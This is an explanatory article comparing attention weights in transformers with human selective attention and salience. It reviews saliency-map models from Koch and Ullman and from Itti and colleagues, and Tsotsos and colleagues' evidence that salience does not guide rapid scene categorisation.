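# Attention in transformers and attention in human vision: salience, early selection and what the comparison shows

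## What "attention" means in psychology and in neural networks

In psychology, attention is the ability to process part of what the senses take in more fully than the rest. In machine learning, the word refers to a computation inside the transformer, the type of neural network used in most current language models and many image models. A person looking for keys on a cluttered table sees sharply only near the point of gaze. She moves her eyes several times a second, to a glint of metal, then to the gap beside a mug, and may never notice half of what is on the table. A vision transformer, which takes images as input, divides a photograph of the same table into small square patches, 196 in a common set-up, and each layer processes all of them, including those that show only bare wood.

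As a transformer processes a photograph, it mixes information between patches of the image. The attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, determine how much each patch contributes to the update of another. Researchers often draw these weights over the photograph as a heat map and interpret the bright patches as the ones that stand out or matter. That interpretation confuses the weights with human attention and with salience, which is how much an item stands out from its surroundings because of its visible features, whatever the viewer's goal.

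### Selective attention and its kinds

William James wrote that "everyone knows what attention is", and psychologists have quoted the line ever since, often to disagree with it. In the review *Visual attention*, Woodman (2026) calls the line misleading because it encourages researchers to assume that the scientific term matches their private sense of the word. In everyday speech, attention often means alertness, which a student loses when drifting off in a lecture. Most laboratory work instead concerns selective attention, which means processing some of the available information in preference to the rest. In *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, Lindsay (2020) describes what the many definitions share as "the flexible control of limited computational resources".

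The limit shows up in visual search, the task of finding a target among other items. When the target differs from everything else in one simple feature, such as colour, adding more items slows people little or not at all. When only a combination of features distinguishes the target, as with a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones, each extra item typically adds 10 to 50 milliseconds, according to Woodman. Researchers take this slowing as evidence that people cannot fully process every item at once. Part of the reason may be that each visual neuron responds to one region of the view, and when several objects fall inside that region, its response no longer indicates clearly which features are present.

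Psychologists divide selective attention in several overlapping ways, one of which is whether the eyes move. In overt attention, the eyes move about three times a second to bring the item of interest onto the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the finest resolution. In covert attention, a person attends to a place without moving the eyes to it. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* (2020) credits Hermann von Helmholtz with probably the first systematic study. In a darkened room, he kept his eyes on a pinhole of light and found that he could still attend to a region elsewhere. In similar modern experiments, the participant stares at a central point, sees a cue indicating where a striped pattern will probably appear, and reports the tilt of the stripes. Reports are worse when the pattern appears somewhere else. The input to the eye can be identical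 in both cases, so a recording of eye movements captures only some of what attention does.

Psychologists also classify attention by what drives the selection. Stimulus-driven, or bottom-up, attention depends on properties of the scene, as when a sudden flash draws attention to its location. According to Lindsay, the flash influences covert attention only briefly, from 80 to 130 milliseconds after it appears. Goal-driven, or top-down, attention depends on what the viewer is trying to do. For example, asking someone to judge the age of a person in a picture changes where the viewer looks.

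Attention can select a place, a feature or an object. In experiments, participants told to expect a certain orientation detect faint patterns with that orientation better than patterns with other orientations, and the effect on neurons extends across the whole visual field. On this account, someone who knows the keys are brass would respond more readily to brass-coloured things anywhere on the table. Ciaramitaro and Stoner (2016), in *Beyond Space-Based or Feature-Based Selection*, point out that people experience whole objects rather than separate colours and edges, yet researchers know much less about how attention selects an object than about how it selects a location or a colour.

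### Salience as one influence on attention

Authors differ in how they use "salience". *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase* (2024) uses the term only for attributes of the stimulus that help to guide attention, and excludes the viewer's goals and past experience. The paper measures salience by how long people take to bring their gaze to an item, on the reasoning that people look sooner at the more salient of two items when other things are equal, which they seldom are in ordinary life.

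*Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary negotiated by 21 specialists in visual distraction, illustrates the difference between salience and attention with a standard laboratory display of twelve shapes, nearly all of them green diamonds. One item is a circle and one diamond is red. Each is a singleton, the one item that differs from the rest in some feature. If viewers are told to find the circle, the red diamond is irrelevant to the task, but it stands out in colour as much as before. Its salience is a property of the display, and experiments have to establish whether a given viewer attends to it.

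Many researchers describe the relation between the two with a priority map, which ranks places for attention by combining several influences. The older version combined salience with current goals. More recent work, including *Past and present goals are represented concurrently during visual search* (2026), adds selection history. Viewers favour places where they have found targets before and neglect places that used to hold distractions, largely without awareness. A person who always leaves her keys by the fruit bowl will look there first, even if a red coaster is the most conspicuous thing on the table.

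The example of keys also shows a problem with the laboratory definitions. Liesefeld and colleagues imagine being sent to fetch a friend's car keys from the friend's home. The searcher has never seen these keys, so may have no particular colour or shape to look for. "Car-keyness" is not a feature as the glossary defines the word, which covers mainly sensory properties such as hue and orientation. Salience can make items on the table stand out if they look unlike their neighbours, but it does not supply knowledge of what keys are for or where people leave them.

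### Neural networks and the route of the word into vision

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result, loosely as a neuron does. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine how the units combine their inputs, and training changes these parameters step by step to improve the outputs. Supervised training measures improvement against labels that people have supplied, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog. Self-supervised training uses the data alone. For example, the program might hide part of an image and train the network to predict what is missing. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, but the network calculates new attention weights for every input.

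The convolutional network was the dominant design for images through the 2010s. It applies the same small filters at every position, so information from opposite corners of a picture is combined only after several layers. The computation that people now call attention originated in machine translation.

Neural translation systems of the early 2010s generally used recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and update a running summary. One network compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and another produced the translation from it. Quality fell sharply as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a vector for every source word and mixed those vectors in new proportions for each output word. Mixing helps in translating "the man"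 into French, because the choice between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* depends on the noun. The system gave weight to both "the" and "man" and correctly produced *l'homme*. On an English-to-French test, the change raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

Bahdanau and colleagues called this a soft search. They used the word "attention" in one passage, on the fourth page, to give an intuition for the method. Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* includes recollections from two of them, Bahdanau and Bengio. Bahdanau says that Bengio suggested the word late in the writing, and that the idea owed something to school translation exercises, in which the eyes move back and forth between two texts. Bengio also describes a human translator concentrating on a word or a few words at a time, and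 adds that the group knew of earlier neural networks that attended to different parts of an image. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, claims that he used the term first, in the early 1990s. Turing Post agrees that his ideas were very similar but does not accept that he coined the name.

Both men describe goal-driven selection. A translator looks back at a French word because the next English word depends on it, not because it is printed in bold. The original analogy therefore doesn't support interpreting attention weights as salience.

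Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent networks and kept the attention. Their design, the transformer, was also for translation. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a vector, and updates each vector with a weighted mixture of the others. When the mixture comes from the same sequence, this is called self-attention. Vaswani and colleagues give three reasons for choosing self-attention, all about computing: the amount of computation in each layer, how much of it can run in parallel, and the number of steps between distant words. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, nonetheless list the paper among those motivated by human visual attention.

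The computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of the input's length, because the network compares all pairs of positions (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Self-attention therefore uses more capacity when there is more to process, whereas human selective attention is a way of coping with too little capacity. *From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) does point out a similarity. The attention weights add up to one, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. The paper also stresses that a transformer with enough computing power handles every part of the input at once and never has to shift its focus.

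*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) extended the transformer from sentences to pictures. Comparing every pixel with every other would take too much computation, so the researchers cut each image into patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and fed these to an almost unmodified transformer as if they were words. Little in the design is specific to images, and the network has to learn from examples even which patches lie next to each other. With about 1.3 million labelled training images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. Training on 14 million to 300 million images closed the gap, and the best version reached 88.55% on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. That training was supervised. In a small self-supervised trial, a smaller network trained to predict hidden patches scored 4 points lower than its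 supervised equivalent.

When the input is an image, each token has a location, so the attention weights can be drawn over the image as a map, which invites comparison with human gaze. Dosovitskiy and colleagues printed such maps and reported that their model attends to regions that are "semantically relevant for classification". A region can be relevant to a label without being salient, as a camouflaged moth is to the label "moth". Mehrani and Tsotsos note that computer vision has used the term "attention" since the mid-1970s, long before transformers, with human vision as both inspiration and standard of comparison. They doubt that a new mechanism can make researchers forget this history.

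### Two separate claims

One claim about transformers is that attention weights are not salience, meaning that a patch with a large weight need not stand out. Mehrani and the vision scientist John Tsotsos argue more strongly that self-attention in vision transformers groups patches with similar features, and that the term "attention mechanisms" is a misnomer for it. The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because Tsotsos co-wrote a main source for each. The stronger claim needs its own evidence, because weights that don't follow salience might still resemble some other kind of human attention.

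The other claim is that early selection by salience is a poor account of human perception. Early selection means choosing part of the input by simple physical features before recognising it. For example, someone who glances at a photograph would first pick out the most conspicuous region and only then work out what it contains. *Stimulus Saliency Modulates Pre-Attentive Processing Speed in Human Visual Cortex* (Töllner, Zehetleitner and colleagues, 2011) describes a salience-based architecture as central to a number of theories of visual attention, and reports that people responded faster to targets that stood out more. *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* (Tsotsos, Kotseruba and Wloka, 2019) examines how people say what kind of thing a picture shows after seeing it for a fraction of a second, and concludes that early salience-based selection is quite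 unlikely to play any part. These findings are compatible, because a conspicuous target may speed up a search even if recognising a scene at a glance does not begin with choosing its most conspicuous spot. The conclusion about glances also does not automatically extend to the whole of perception.

Either claim could be true and the other false. Even if people always selected the most salient region first, the weights in a transformer might depend on something else, such as resemblance between patches, since training to name the contents of photographs does not directly reward the network for finding what stands out. People might also recognise a dog in a brief flash without first picking out a region, even if a network's weights matched salience perfectly. To test the claim about weights, researchers have to examine trained models on images in which they know what stands out, whereas they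 need human participants and very short exposures to test the claim about early selection.

Anyone who concludes that transformer attention is unlike human attention because it misses salient items is assuming that human attention picks those items out. That assumption is safe for a display with a single odd item, since people find a red diamond among green ones almost at once. But Tsotsos and colleagues dispute it for recognition at a glance, so a transformer's failure to favour salient regions would not by itself make it a bad model of that ability. Mehrani and Tsotsos have a narrower reason for testing salience. They argue that a vision transformer passes information only from image to output, so any attention in it could only be stimulus-driven.

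## How a saliency map selects a place before recognition

Early selection needs a rule that works before the input has been recognized. Salience can provide one, and a saliency map expresses it in a form that a computer, or possibly a brain, could use. The idea of selecting by simple physical properties is older than saliency maps and comes from research on hearing.

### Broadbent's filter and feature integration theory

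In an experiment described in Broadbent's (1958) *Perception and Communication*, two voices asked different questions at the same time about a sheet of symbols. Listeners did better when a visual signal indicated beforehand which voice to answer than when the signal came after the questions. The same sounds reached their ears either way, so masking of one sound by the other could not fully explain the difficulty. Broadbent concluded that the nervous system acts to some extent as a single channel of limited capacity. A filter ahead of the channel admits sounds that share a physical property, such as pitch, loudness or direction, and the rest can wait for a few seconds in a temporary store. A listener can therefore follow the higher of two voices without first understanding what the lower one is saying.

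In Broadbent's theory, selection depended on current needs as well as salience. Intense sounds were more likely to pass the filter, but so was anything that met a need, such as food for an animal that had gone 24 hours without it. Other psychologists soon proposed that selection happens later, or that the filter only weakens what it rejects. But the division into two stages lasted, with the physical properties of everything processed first and the meaning of a small part afterwards.

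Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed a comparable division for vision. On their account, the visual system registers features such as colour and orientation automatically, across the whole view at once. It needs attention, which they called the "glue", to combine these features into objects, one place at a time. Without attention, a viewer might detect both redness and roundness but attach them to the wrong items. Treisman and Gelade admitted that they had stated the hypothesis in an extreme form, which at first seemed implausible even to them.

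In their first experiment, six people searched cards bearing 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The background letters were brown Ts and green Xs. When the target was a green T, search times rose in a straight line with the number of letters, consistent with checking the letters one by one at about 60 milliseconds each. The line was roughly twice as steep for cards without a target. Such a search would produce this difference, because a person would find a target halfway through on average but would have to check every letter before reporting that there was none. When the target was a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds to the time taken to find it.

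If the theory is right, a viewer has to attend to the place where a green T appears before she can identify it. That raises the question of which place she should attend to first.

### Koch and Ullman's selection cycle

Koch and Ullman (1985), in *Shifts in selective visual attention*, proposed a network of simple neuron-like units for selecting a place. In an earlier version, *Selecting one Among the Many* (1984), they explained why a visual system would need to do this. Counting objects or recognising a complex shape takes a series of operations, and running all of them everywhere at once would require an impossible amount of hardware. Suppose an object could occupy any combination of places in a display. Nine places would allow 511 combinations, and thirty would allow more than a billion. If each object fits within one place, examining the places in turn takes at most nine steps in the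 first case and thirty in the second.

Choosing a place must also take little computation. A system that recognised the contents of every place to find the interesting ones would already have done the most demanding work. Koch and Ullman therefore proposed choosing places by salience, or conspicuity, which a network can compute from local contrast without recognising any objects.

The cycle begins with a set of feature maps, each covering one elementary property, such as colour, orientation or direction of movement. Neighbouring places in the scene are neighbours in each map. Within a map, nearby units that respond to similar features inhibit one another, so a red blob among other red blobs produces a weaker response than the same blob among green ones. The saliency map combines the responses from all these maps into one number for each place.

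A display of nine bars, eight green and one red, shows the arithmetic in simplified form. The difference between two bars is 1 if their colours differ and 0 if they match, and a bar's salience is its mean difference from the other eight. The red bar differs from all eight, so it scores 8/8 = 1. Each green bar differs only from the red one, so it scores 1/8 = 0.125. The red bar's score depends on the colours of the other bars, since a single green bar among eight red ones would also score 1.

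This calculation is a simplification because it uses the mean over the whole display, which gives every green bar the same score. In Koch and Ullman's network, inhibition acts between neighbours, so a green bar beside the red one would stand out slightly more than one in a far corner.

A saliency map that combines several features does not record which feature makes a place stand out. If we tilt one of the green bars, score orientation in the same way as colour, and average the two scores, the red bar and the tilted bar each get (1 + 0.125)/2 = 0.5625. The map marks both places as equally salient, and a later step has to recover that one stands out by colour and the other by orientation.

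Before that, a winner-take-all network finds the largest value in the saliency map and sets all the other outputs to zero. In the original display, only the red bar's output stays above zero. Koch and Ullman arranged the network like a knockout tournament. It compares the activity of units in small groups, the most active unit in each group advances to the next round, and a second set of connections traces the overall winner back to its place in the map. With a million inputs, about the number of fibres in the optic nerve, and ten units to a group, this takes at most 12 steps. Koch and Ullman judged that speed broadly compatible with the 30 to 50 milliseconds that people need to shift attention.

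In Koch and Ullman's model, the network next routes the winning place's features from the feature maps to a central representation, where the analysis of shape can begin. Until then, the central representation can indicate that the view contains something red, something green and something upright, but not which of these features belong together. Afterwards it holds only the features of that place, so if red and upright are both present, they must belong to the same item.

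After a place wins, the network suppresses its value in the saliency map so that the next most salient place can take over. Otherwise the red bar would keep winning. In the nine-bar display, suppressing the red bar leaves eight green bars tied at 0.125, and the tournament may not produce a unique winner when values are exactly equal. Koch and Ullman also proposed a bonus for places near the current one, which would favour the red bar's neighbours, and another for places with similar features. Similar items therefore inhibit one another before selection, but once the network has selected one of them, it favours others nearby that share its features.

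### The Itti, Koch and Niebur algorithm

Koch and Ullman did not specify how to compute these maps from a photograph. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a method in enough detail to run the whole cycle on a computer.

Their program makes nine versions of the image, numbered 0 to 8, each half the width and height of the one before. To measure contrast at a place, it computes the difference between a pixel in a finer version, called the centre, and the corresponding pixel in a coarser version, called the surround. A coarse pixel summarises a wider area, so the difference indicates how much the place differs from its surroundings. The centre comes from version 2, 3 or 4, and the surround from a version three or four steps coarser, which gives six pairs. Using several pairs lets the program respond to both small and large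 items.

The program computes these differences for brightness, for two colour contrasts (red against green and blue against yellow) and for four orientations. It uses six pairs for each of these seven properties, which gives 42 feature maps. If the program simply added the maps up, clutter in most of them could hide an item that stood out strongly in only a few. To prevent this, it first rescales every map to run from 0 to the same maximum, M. It then finds the average, m, of all the local peaks except the highest, and multiplies the whole map by (M − m)².

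With M set to 1, a map keeps 64% of its strength if its other peaks average 0.2, but only 1% if they average 0.9. In the nine-bar display, the red–green maps would keep much of their strength because each has one dominant peak. A map of upright edges with nine equal peaks would drop to zero because no peak stands out.

The program adds the normalised maps into one map for intensity (I), one for colour (C) and one for orientation (O). It normalises these three maps with the same operation, written N, and averages them:

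S = [N(I) + N(C) + N(O)] / 3

The result, S, is the input to the saliency map. For a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, S has 40 by 30 places. The three maps are normalised separately on the assumption that similar features compete strongly for salience, whereas colour, brightness and orientation contribute independently.

A winner-take-all network then moves a disc-shaped focus to the highest value on the saliency map. The program suppresses that area for the equivalent of 500 to 900 milliseconds, and the focus jumps to a new place every 30 to 70 milliseconds. In one photograph, the focus went first to an orange telephone box.

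On artificial displays, the program always selected an item with a unique colour, intensity, size or orientation first, however many other items there were. When only a combination of features distinguished the target, search time rose linearly with the number of items, as it had for Treisman and Gelade's participants. Local contrast is therefore enough to reproduce two well-known patterns in human search. The program uses no information about goals or objects, and it misses an item that differs from the others only in a feature it does not measure, such as the way two lines meet.

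Itti and colleagues had more difficulty evaluating the model on photographs, because they had no objective standard for which places are most salient and observers may disagree. Still, they reported that most of the places the model selected contained objects of interest, such as faces, flags, people, buildings or vehicles.

### From recognition to eye movements

Researchers now usually judge saliency models by how well they predict where people look. Tsotsos and colleagues point out that Koch and Ullman originally meant the saliency map to find useful places for recognition, and did not treat eye movements as its outcome.

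Tsotsos, Kotseruba and Wloka (2016), in *A Focus on Selection for Fixation*, trace the link between saliency maps and eye movements to perhaps 1988, when James Clark and Nicola Ferrier used a saliency map to aim a robot's cameras. *A saliency-based search mechanism for overt and covert shifts of visual attention* (2000) applied the map to models of search with and without eye movements. Eye movements are a practical way to test these models because an eye tracker can record them, whereas nobody can directly observe which place a viewer's brain has selected for recognition. Researchers show people photographs, record where their eyes pause (their fixations) and score each model by how well its map matches those places. Veale, Hafed and Yoshida (2017), in *How is visual salience computed in the brain?*, call the saliency map an efficient predictor of eye movements.

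The scores have problems even as measures of gaze. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a model can raise its score by favouring the centre of every picture. A photograph also stays the same as the eyes move across it, whereas in ordinary life each eye movement changes the view, and with it the contrast between a place and its surroundings.

Even if a model predicted fixations perfectly, that would not show that salience comes before recognition. Itti and colleagues found that conspicuous places in photographs often contain people and other objects. If viewers look at a face because they have already recognised it, a map of local contrast can predict the fixation without helping to cause it.

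*Modeling guidance and recognition in categorical search* (Zelinsky, Peng and colleagues, 2013) found evidence that recognition can guide the eyes. People searched for a teddy bear among four objects. When a bear was present, they tended to look at it first. When it was absent, they looked first at the objects that most resembled one. The researchers trained computer models to tell sharp pictures of bears from other objects, then tested them on blurred pictures, which approximate what people see away from the point of gaze. One of the models predicted almost perfectly both where people looked first and how accurately they identified the object once they looked at it. Zelinsky and colleagues concluded that guidance is the recognition of blurred objects rather than a separate process.

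The experiment shows that an accurate map of fixations can come from a process that already uses knowledge of objects. Its participants had a target in mind, so it does not rule out that salience guides the eyes when someone looks around without an aim.

### The search for a saliency map in the brain

Researchers have also looked for the map in the brain. Koch and Ullman suggested two sites early in the visual pathway, the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye, and the primary visual cortex, or V1. Itti and colleagues favoured the posterior parietal cortex, which is later in the pathway, and the pulvinar, part of the thalamus. Others have proposed the frontal eye fields and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct gaze.

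In *Superior colliculus neurons encode a visual saliency map during free viewing*, White, Berg and colleagues (2017) recorded from single neurons in the superior colliculus while three monkeys watched videos of natural scenes. In the superficial layers, 27 of 34 neurons fired more when a computer model assigned higher salience to the region they responded to. This held whether the monkey was about to look towards that region or in the opposite direction. In the intermediate layers, firing varied reliably with salience only when the monkey was about to look towards the region.

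The superficial neurons responded at least as strongly to a highly salient place that the monkey was about to look away from as to a less salient place it was about to look at, so they could not have determined gaze by themselves. White and colleagues therefore describe the superficial layers as a saliency map and associate the intermediate layers with a priority map, which also reflects goals.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The superficial layers of the primary visual cortex create a saliency map*, argue that the map arises in V1. They scanned 20 people with a technique fine enough to separate layers of the cortex. Participants counted faint brightness changes at the centre of the screen, which also showed a small group of bars whose orientation differed from a uniform background by either 15 or 90 degrees. The extra response to the more salient 90-degree group was strongest in the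 superficial layers of V1 and the middle layers of the parietal area. Signals travelling forward through the cortex arrive mainly in middle layers, so this suggests that salience originates in V1 and passes to the parietal cortex. If so, the brain may not need a separate combined map, because the firing of V1's feature-selective neurons could represent salience directly. The scans did not cover the superior colliculus, so the argument against an origin there rests on the pattern of layers in the cortex.

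Tsotsos and colleagues had already questioned earlier claims to have found the map. Salience can be computed from activity in any area that preserves enough information about an image. Decoding it from an area's activity therefore shows that the information is present, but the brain may not use it there to control behaviour. This would explain why so many sites look like saliency maps. Tsotsos and colleagues ask for evidence that activity in one area, on its own, causes the behaviour.

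The V1 study goes beyond decoding. It estimates the direction in which signals travel and finds that the response in V1's superficial layers correlates with how much salience helps a person detect the bars. This correlation is weaker evidence than the causal test would provide. Liu and colleagues cite a more direct intervention, in which other researchers inactivated the posterior parietal cortex of monkeys and weakened the link between salience and visually guided behaviour. That result implies that the parietal cortex contributes to the behaviour, but it could be using salience signals computed elsewhere. The monkeys watching videos and the people counting brightness changes also did not have to identify an object, so even a confirmed map in V1 would not show whether recognition has to wait for it.

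## Testing whether salience guides recognition at a glance

Tracking eye movements tests only indirectly whether salience guides recognition. A more direct test uses pictures that people can recognise before they have time to move their eyes. Psychologists had already collected suitable pictures to measure how quickly people recognise them.

### How quickly people recognise a picture

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked participants, who had never seen them before, to decide whether each one contained an animal. Participants averaged 94% correct. Electrical activity recorded from the front of the scalp began to differ between animal and non-animal trials about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, so by then the brain had done enough processing to tell the two kinds of picture apart.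 A reaction time would overestimate this interval because it includes the time needed to move the hand.

Practice does not seem to make this categorisation faster. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new scenes as fast as the familiar ones. The photographs came from commercial collections, and Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues (2010), in *Animal detection in natural scenes*, warned that such collections may be less natural than researchers presume. Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner (2013), in *Animal Detection in Natural Images*, built a new collection without some of the suspected flaws and obtained brain responses similar to those in the earlier reports.

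The screen after each animal photograph was blank, so the brain could keep processing the picture after its 20-millisecond flash ended. In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) made this harder by showing six or twelve photographs in a row with no gap, so that each picture interfered with the processing of the one before. Each stayed on screen for 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds. Participants had to report whether the sequence included a picture that fitted a name, such as "smiling couple" or "bear catching fish". Half of them read the name just before the sequence and half just after it.

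Both groups performed better than chance at every duration. In the six-picture sequences, knowing the name in advance helped substantially at 80 milliseconds but not at all at 13. Potter and colleagues concluded that a single forward pass, in which signals travel from the eye through successive brain areas without later areas sending anything back, can be enough for recognition. They estimated that a round trip between higher and lower areas takes at least 50 milliseconds, so the next picture should have interrupted any feedback at the two shortest durations. Performance declined gradually with shorter durations, with no sharp drop at 50 milliseconds.

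Maguire and Howe (2016) disputed the result in *Failure to detect meaning in RSVP at 27 ms per picture*. If they are right, people need to see a picture for longer than the 13-millisecond result suggests. The estimate of 150 milliseconds for deciding whether a picture shows an animal comes from a different kind of experiment, and this dispute does not affect it.

A limit of 150 milliseconds leaves very little time to select a region. A neuron takes roughly 10 milliseconds to combine its inputs and pass on a result, so the brain can complete about 15 successive steps. Tsotsos and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that recognition needs at least ten of these steps, or about 100 milliseconds. The remaining 50 milliseconds or so would allow about one shift of attention, which Koch and Ullman assumed takes 30 to 50 milliseconds. The brain could not examine one region, reject it and move on to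 another, so if salience guides recognition at a glance, the most salient place must be on the target.

### Running saliency models on the original photographs

In their 2019 study of rapid categorisation, Tsotsos and colleagues tested whether salience guides recognition at a glance, using the photographs from both experiments. The animal set has 2,000 pictures, 996 of them with an animal. The set from the rapid sequences has 1,711, of which 366 contain a named target. Hand-drawn outlines marked the area each target covers.

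The researchers ran eight models on these pictures and took the highest point on each map as the first place the model would select. Seven of the models predict fixations, ranging from the 1998 program of Itti and colleagues to DeepGaze II, which uses a deep neural network and was among the best predictors of fixations at the time. The eighth estimates "objectness", or how likely a region is to contain an object of any kind. As a control, the researchers scored a method that always selects the centre of the picture.

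To compare the models with people, Tsotsos and colleagues had to decide what counts as a useful selection. Participants in the original experiments looked at the centre of the screen and could not move their eyes in time, so they saw only the middle of each picture sharply. The researchers therefore took account of the parafovea, which they treated as the region within 2.5 degrees of the point of gaze. On a screen 57 centimetres away, this is a circle about 5 centimetres across. They scored every model by four rules, each stricter than plain overlap with the target except the most lenient:

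- **Target only:** the selected point falls anywhere on the target.
- **Target and parafovea:** the point falls on a part of the target that lies inside the parafovea.
- **27% rule (animal pictures):** in addition, at least 27% of the target's area lies inside the parafovea.
- **41% rule (sequence pictures):** the same, with at least 41% of the target's area inside.

The area thresholds come from matching human accuracy. People were right about 94% of the animal pictures, and 94% of the animals had at least 27% of their area in the parafovea. For the sequence pictures, accuracy was 73% and the threshold was 41%.

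When a point anywhere on the target counted, several models approached human performance. When the point also had to lie in the parafovea, only eDN, which combines several small neural networks, came close to people on the sequence pictures, and no model did on the animal pictures. Under the 27% rule, the best model scored 70%, against 94% for people. Under the 41% rule, eDN scored highest among the models but somewhat below the human score of 73%. The control that always selects the centre did almost as well as the best models, and sometimes better than all of them. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and Wloka's *Correction* (2019) replaced three incorrect figures, including the plots of these scores, and the corrected paper reaches the same conclusion.

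People who viewed the animal pictures had an advantage over the models because they knew what to look for, and none of the models can take instructions. In the rapid sequences, people who did not know the target in advance scored roughly 10% lower. If we take 10% off the human score for animals, two models, DeepGaze II and SALICON, do better than people under the most lenient rule, but the models still fall short under the stricter rules.

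Both models also take too many steps to count as early selection. Tsotsos and colleagues estimate that SALICON needs 16 successive stages of computation and DeepGaze II needs 19, more than the 15 available for the entire task. The program of Itti and colleagues needs only three. DeepGaze II and SALICON build on networks already trained to classify objects, so their maps draw on knowledge of what objects look like. A brain that selected places this way would have to carry out much of the recognition process before it selected anything.

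### Cropping the pictures

The success of the control suggests a simpler explanation of human performance. Most of the animals were near the middle of the picture, where participants were already looking, so participants may not have needed to select a region.

Tsotsos and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with 17 people. Each picture appeared for 20 milliseconds, and participants pressed the space bar if they saw an animal. In one condition they saw the whole picture. In the other, a plain grey background replaced everything outside the parafovea.

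Accuracy was 93% for full pictures, close to the original 94%, and 85% for cropped ones. In both conditions, people did better when more of the animal lay inside the parafovea. With full pictures, about 30% of the animal had to be inside it for high accuracy. The researchers concluded that having a reasonable amount of the target near the point of gaze is enough to categorise it well, and that selecting a region by any method would add little.

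The rest of the picture still helped. Cropping roughly doubled the error rate, from 7% to 15%. Some of the added errors may have occurred because cropping a large animal can remove its head, wings or antlers. But people also wrongly pressed the bar more often for pictures without an animal, 15% of the time instead of 7%, which missing body parts cannot explain. The surroundings apparently help people decide that no animal is present.

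The effect of the parafovea also does not by itself show whether people use salience, because the three best saliency models improved in the same way as people. They were more likely to select the animal when more of it lay near the centre. A larger animal covers more of the picture, so a model has a better chance of selecting it.

### A perfect recogniser and pictures without animals

A saliency model only selects a place, so it can't determine whether a picture contains an animal. Tsotsos and colleagues therefore imagined adding an ideal decision stage that always correctly identifies what is at the selected place. Under the 27% rule, the best model selects the animal in 70% of the pictures that contain one, so the decision stage would classify those pictures correctly. It would also classify every picture without an animal correctly. Half of the pictures contain animals, so its overall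 accuracy would be (0.70 + 1.00)/2 = 0.85.

| | Correct on pictures with an animal | Correct on pictures without one | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, full pictures | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| People, cropped pictures | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Monkeys, new pictures | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Best saliency model with ideal decision stage | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The monkey results come from an earlier experiment of the same type. Tsotsos and colleagues write that even an ideal decision stage does not bring saliency models near human or monkey performance. In overall accuracy, however, the combination equals people on cropped pictures and slightly exceeds monkeys on new ones. It is much worse at finding animals, with a hit rate of 0.70 against 0.88 or more for the people and monkeys. It scores perfectly on pictures without animals because the decision stage is assumed never to make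 recognition mistakes.

The calculation also depends heavily on the scoring rule. Under the most lenient rule, two models exceed the reduced human score of about 84%. A hit rate of 0.84 would give the ideal stage an overall accuracy of 0.92, almost the same as people's accuracy with full pictures.

Tsotsos and colleagues see a deeper problem in the pictures without animals. Every saliency map has a highest point, even for an empty beach. The decision stage would examine that point, find no animal and give the correct answer, but it could not rule out an animal elsewhere. Within 150 milliseconds it has no time to check a second place. The brain might run a second process that takes in the whole picture, but that process would always have to be running, because the brain could not detect in time that the selected region was the wrong one. Its answer would be more reliable than one based on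 a single region, so the brain could ignore salience.

This is a good argument against salience being the only way to decide reliably that a picture contains no animal. It is a weaker argument about accuracy, because a system can usually be right without being certain. If the most salient place nearly always contained the animal when there was one, answering "no" after a single look would rarely be a mistake. People are not certain either, since they missed 6% of the animals in full pictures. A sharper test would compare individual pictures to see whether people tend to miss an animal when something else is more conspicuous. Tsotsos and colleagues compared averages over groups of pictures, which cannot show this.

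### How strong the evidence is

The interpretation of these results depends largely on whether the stricter scoring rules are fair. A model that selected every target could score at most 94% under the 27% rule, because only 94% of the animals have that much of their area in the parafovea. Under the 41% rule it could score at most 73%. The researchers set these limits to match human accuracy, so no model could have done better than people. They acknowledge part of the problem with the example of an elk that has only 25% of its area in the parafovea. A model that points straight at this elk gets no credit. But they argue that the rules can also be too lenient, since a model may get credit for an animal too small for people to recognise, and that their own experiment supports a threshold near 30%.

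Requiring the point to lie in the parafovea is easier to defend, because vision is less sharp further out. But early selection could in principle work through covert attention. If people can categorise an animal outside the parafovea, selecting it there is useful. The rule also favours the control, since the centre of the picture always lies within the parafovea.

The comparison equates scores for selecting a target with scores for categorising a picture, although the tasks are different. The targets in the rapid sequences included a swan, a traffic jam and a narrow street. A single point on a swan is a useful place to look, but it is less clear which point would be enough to tell that a street is narrow.

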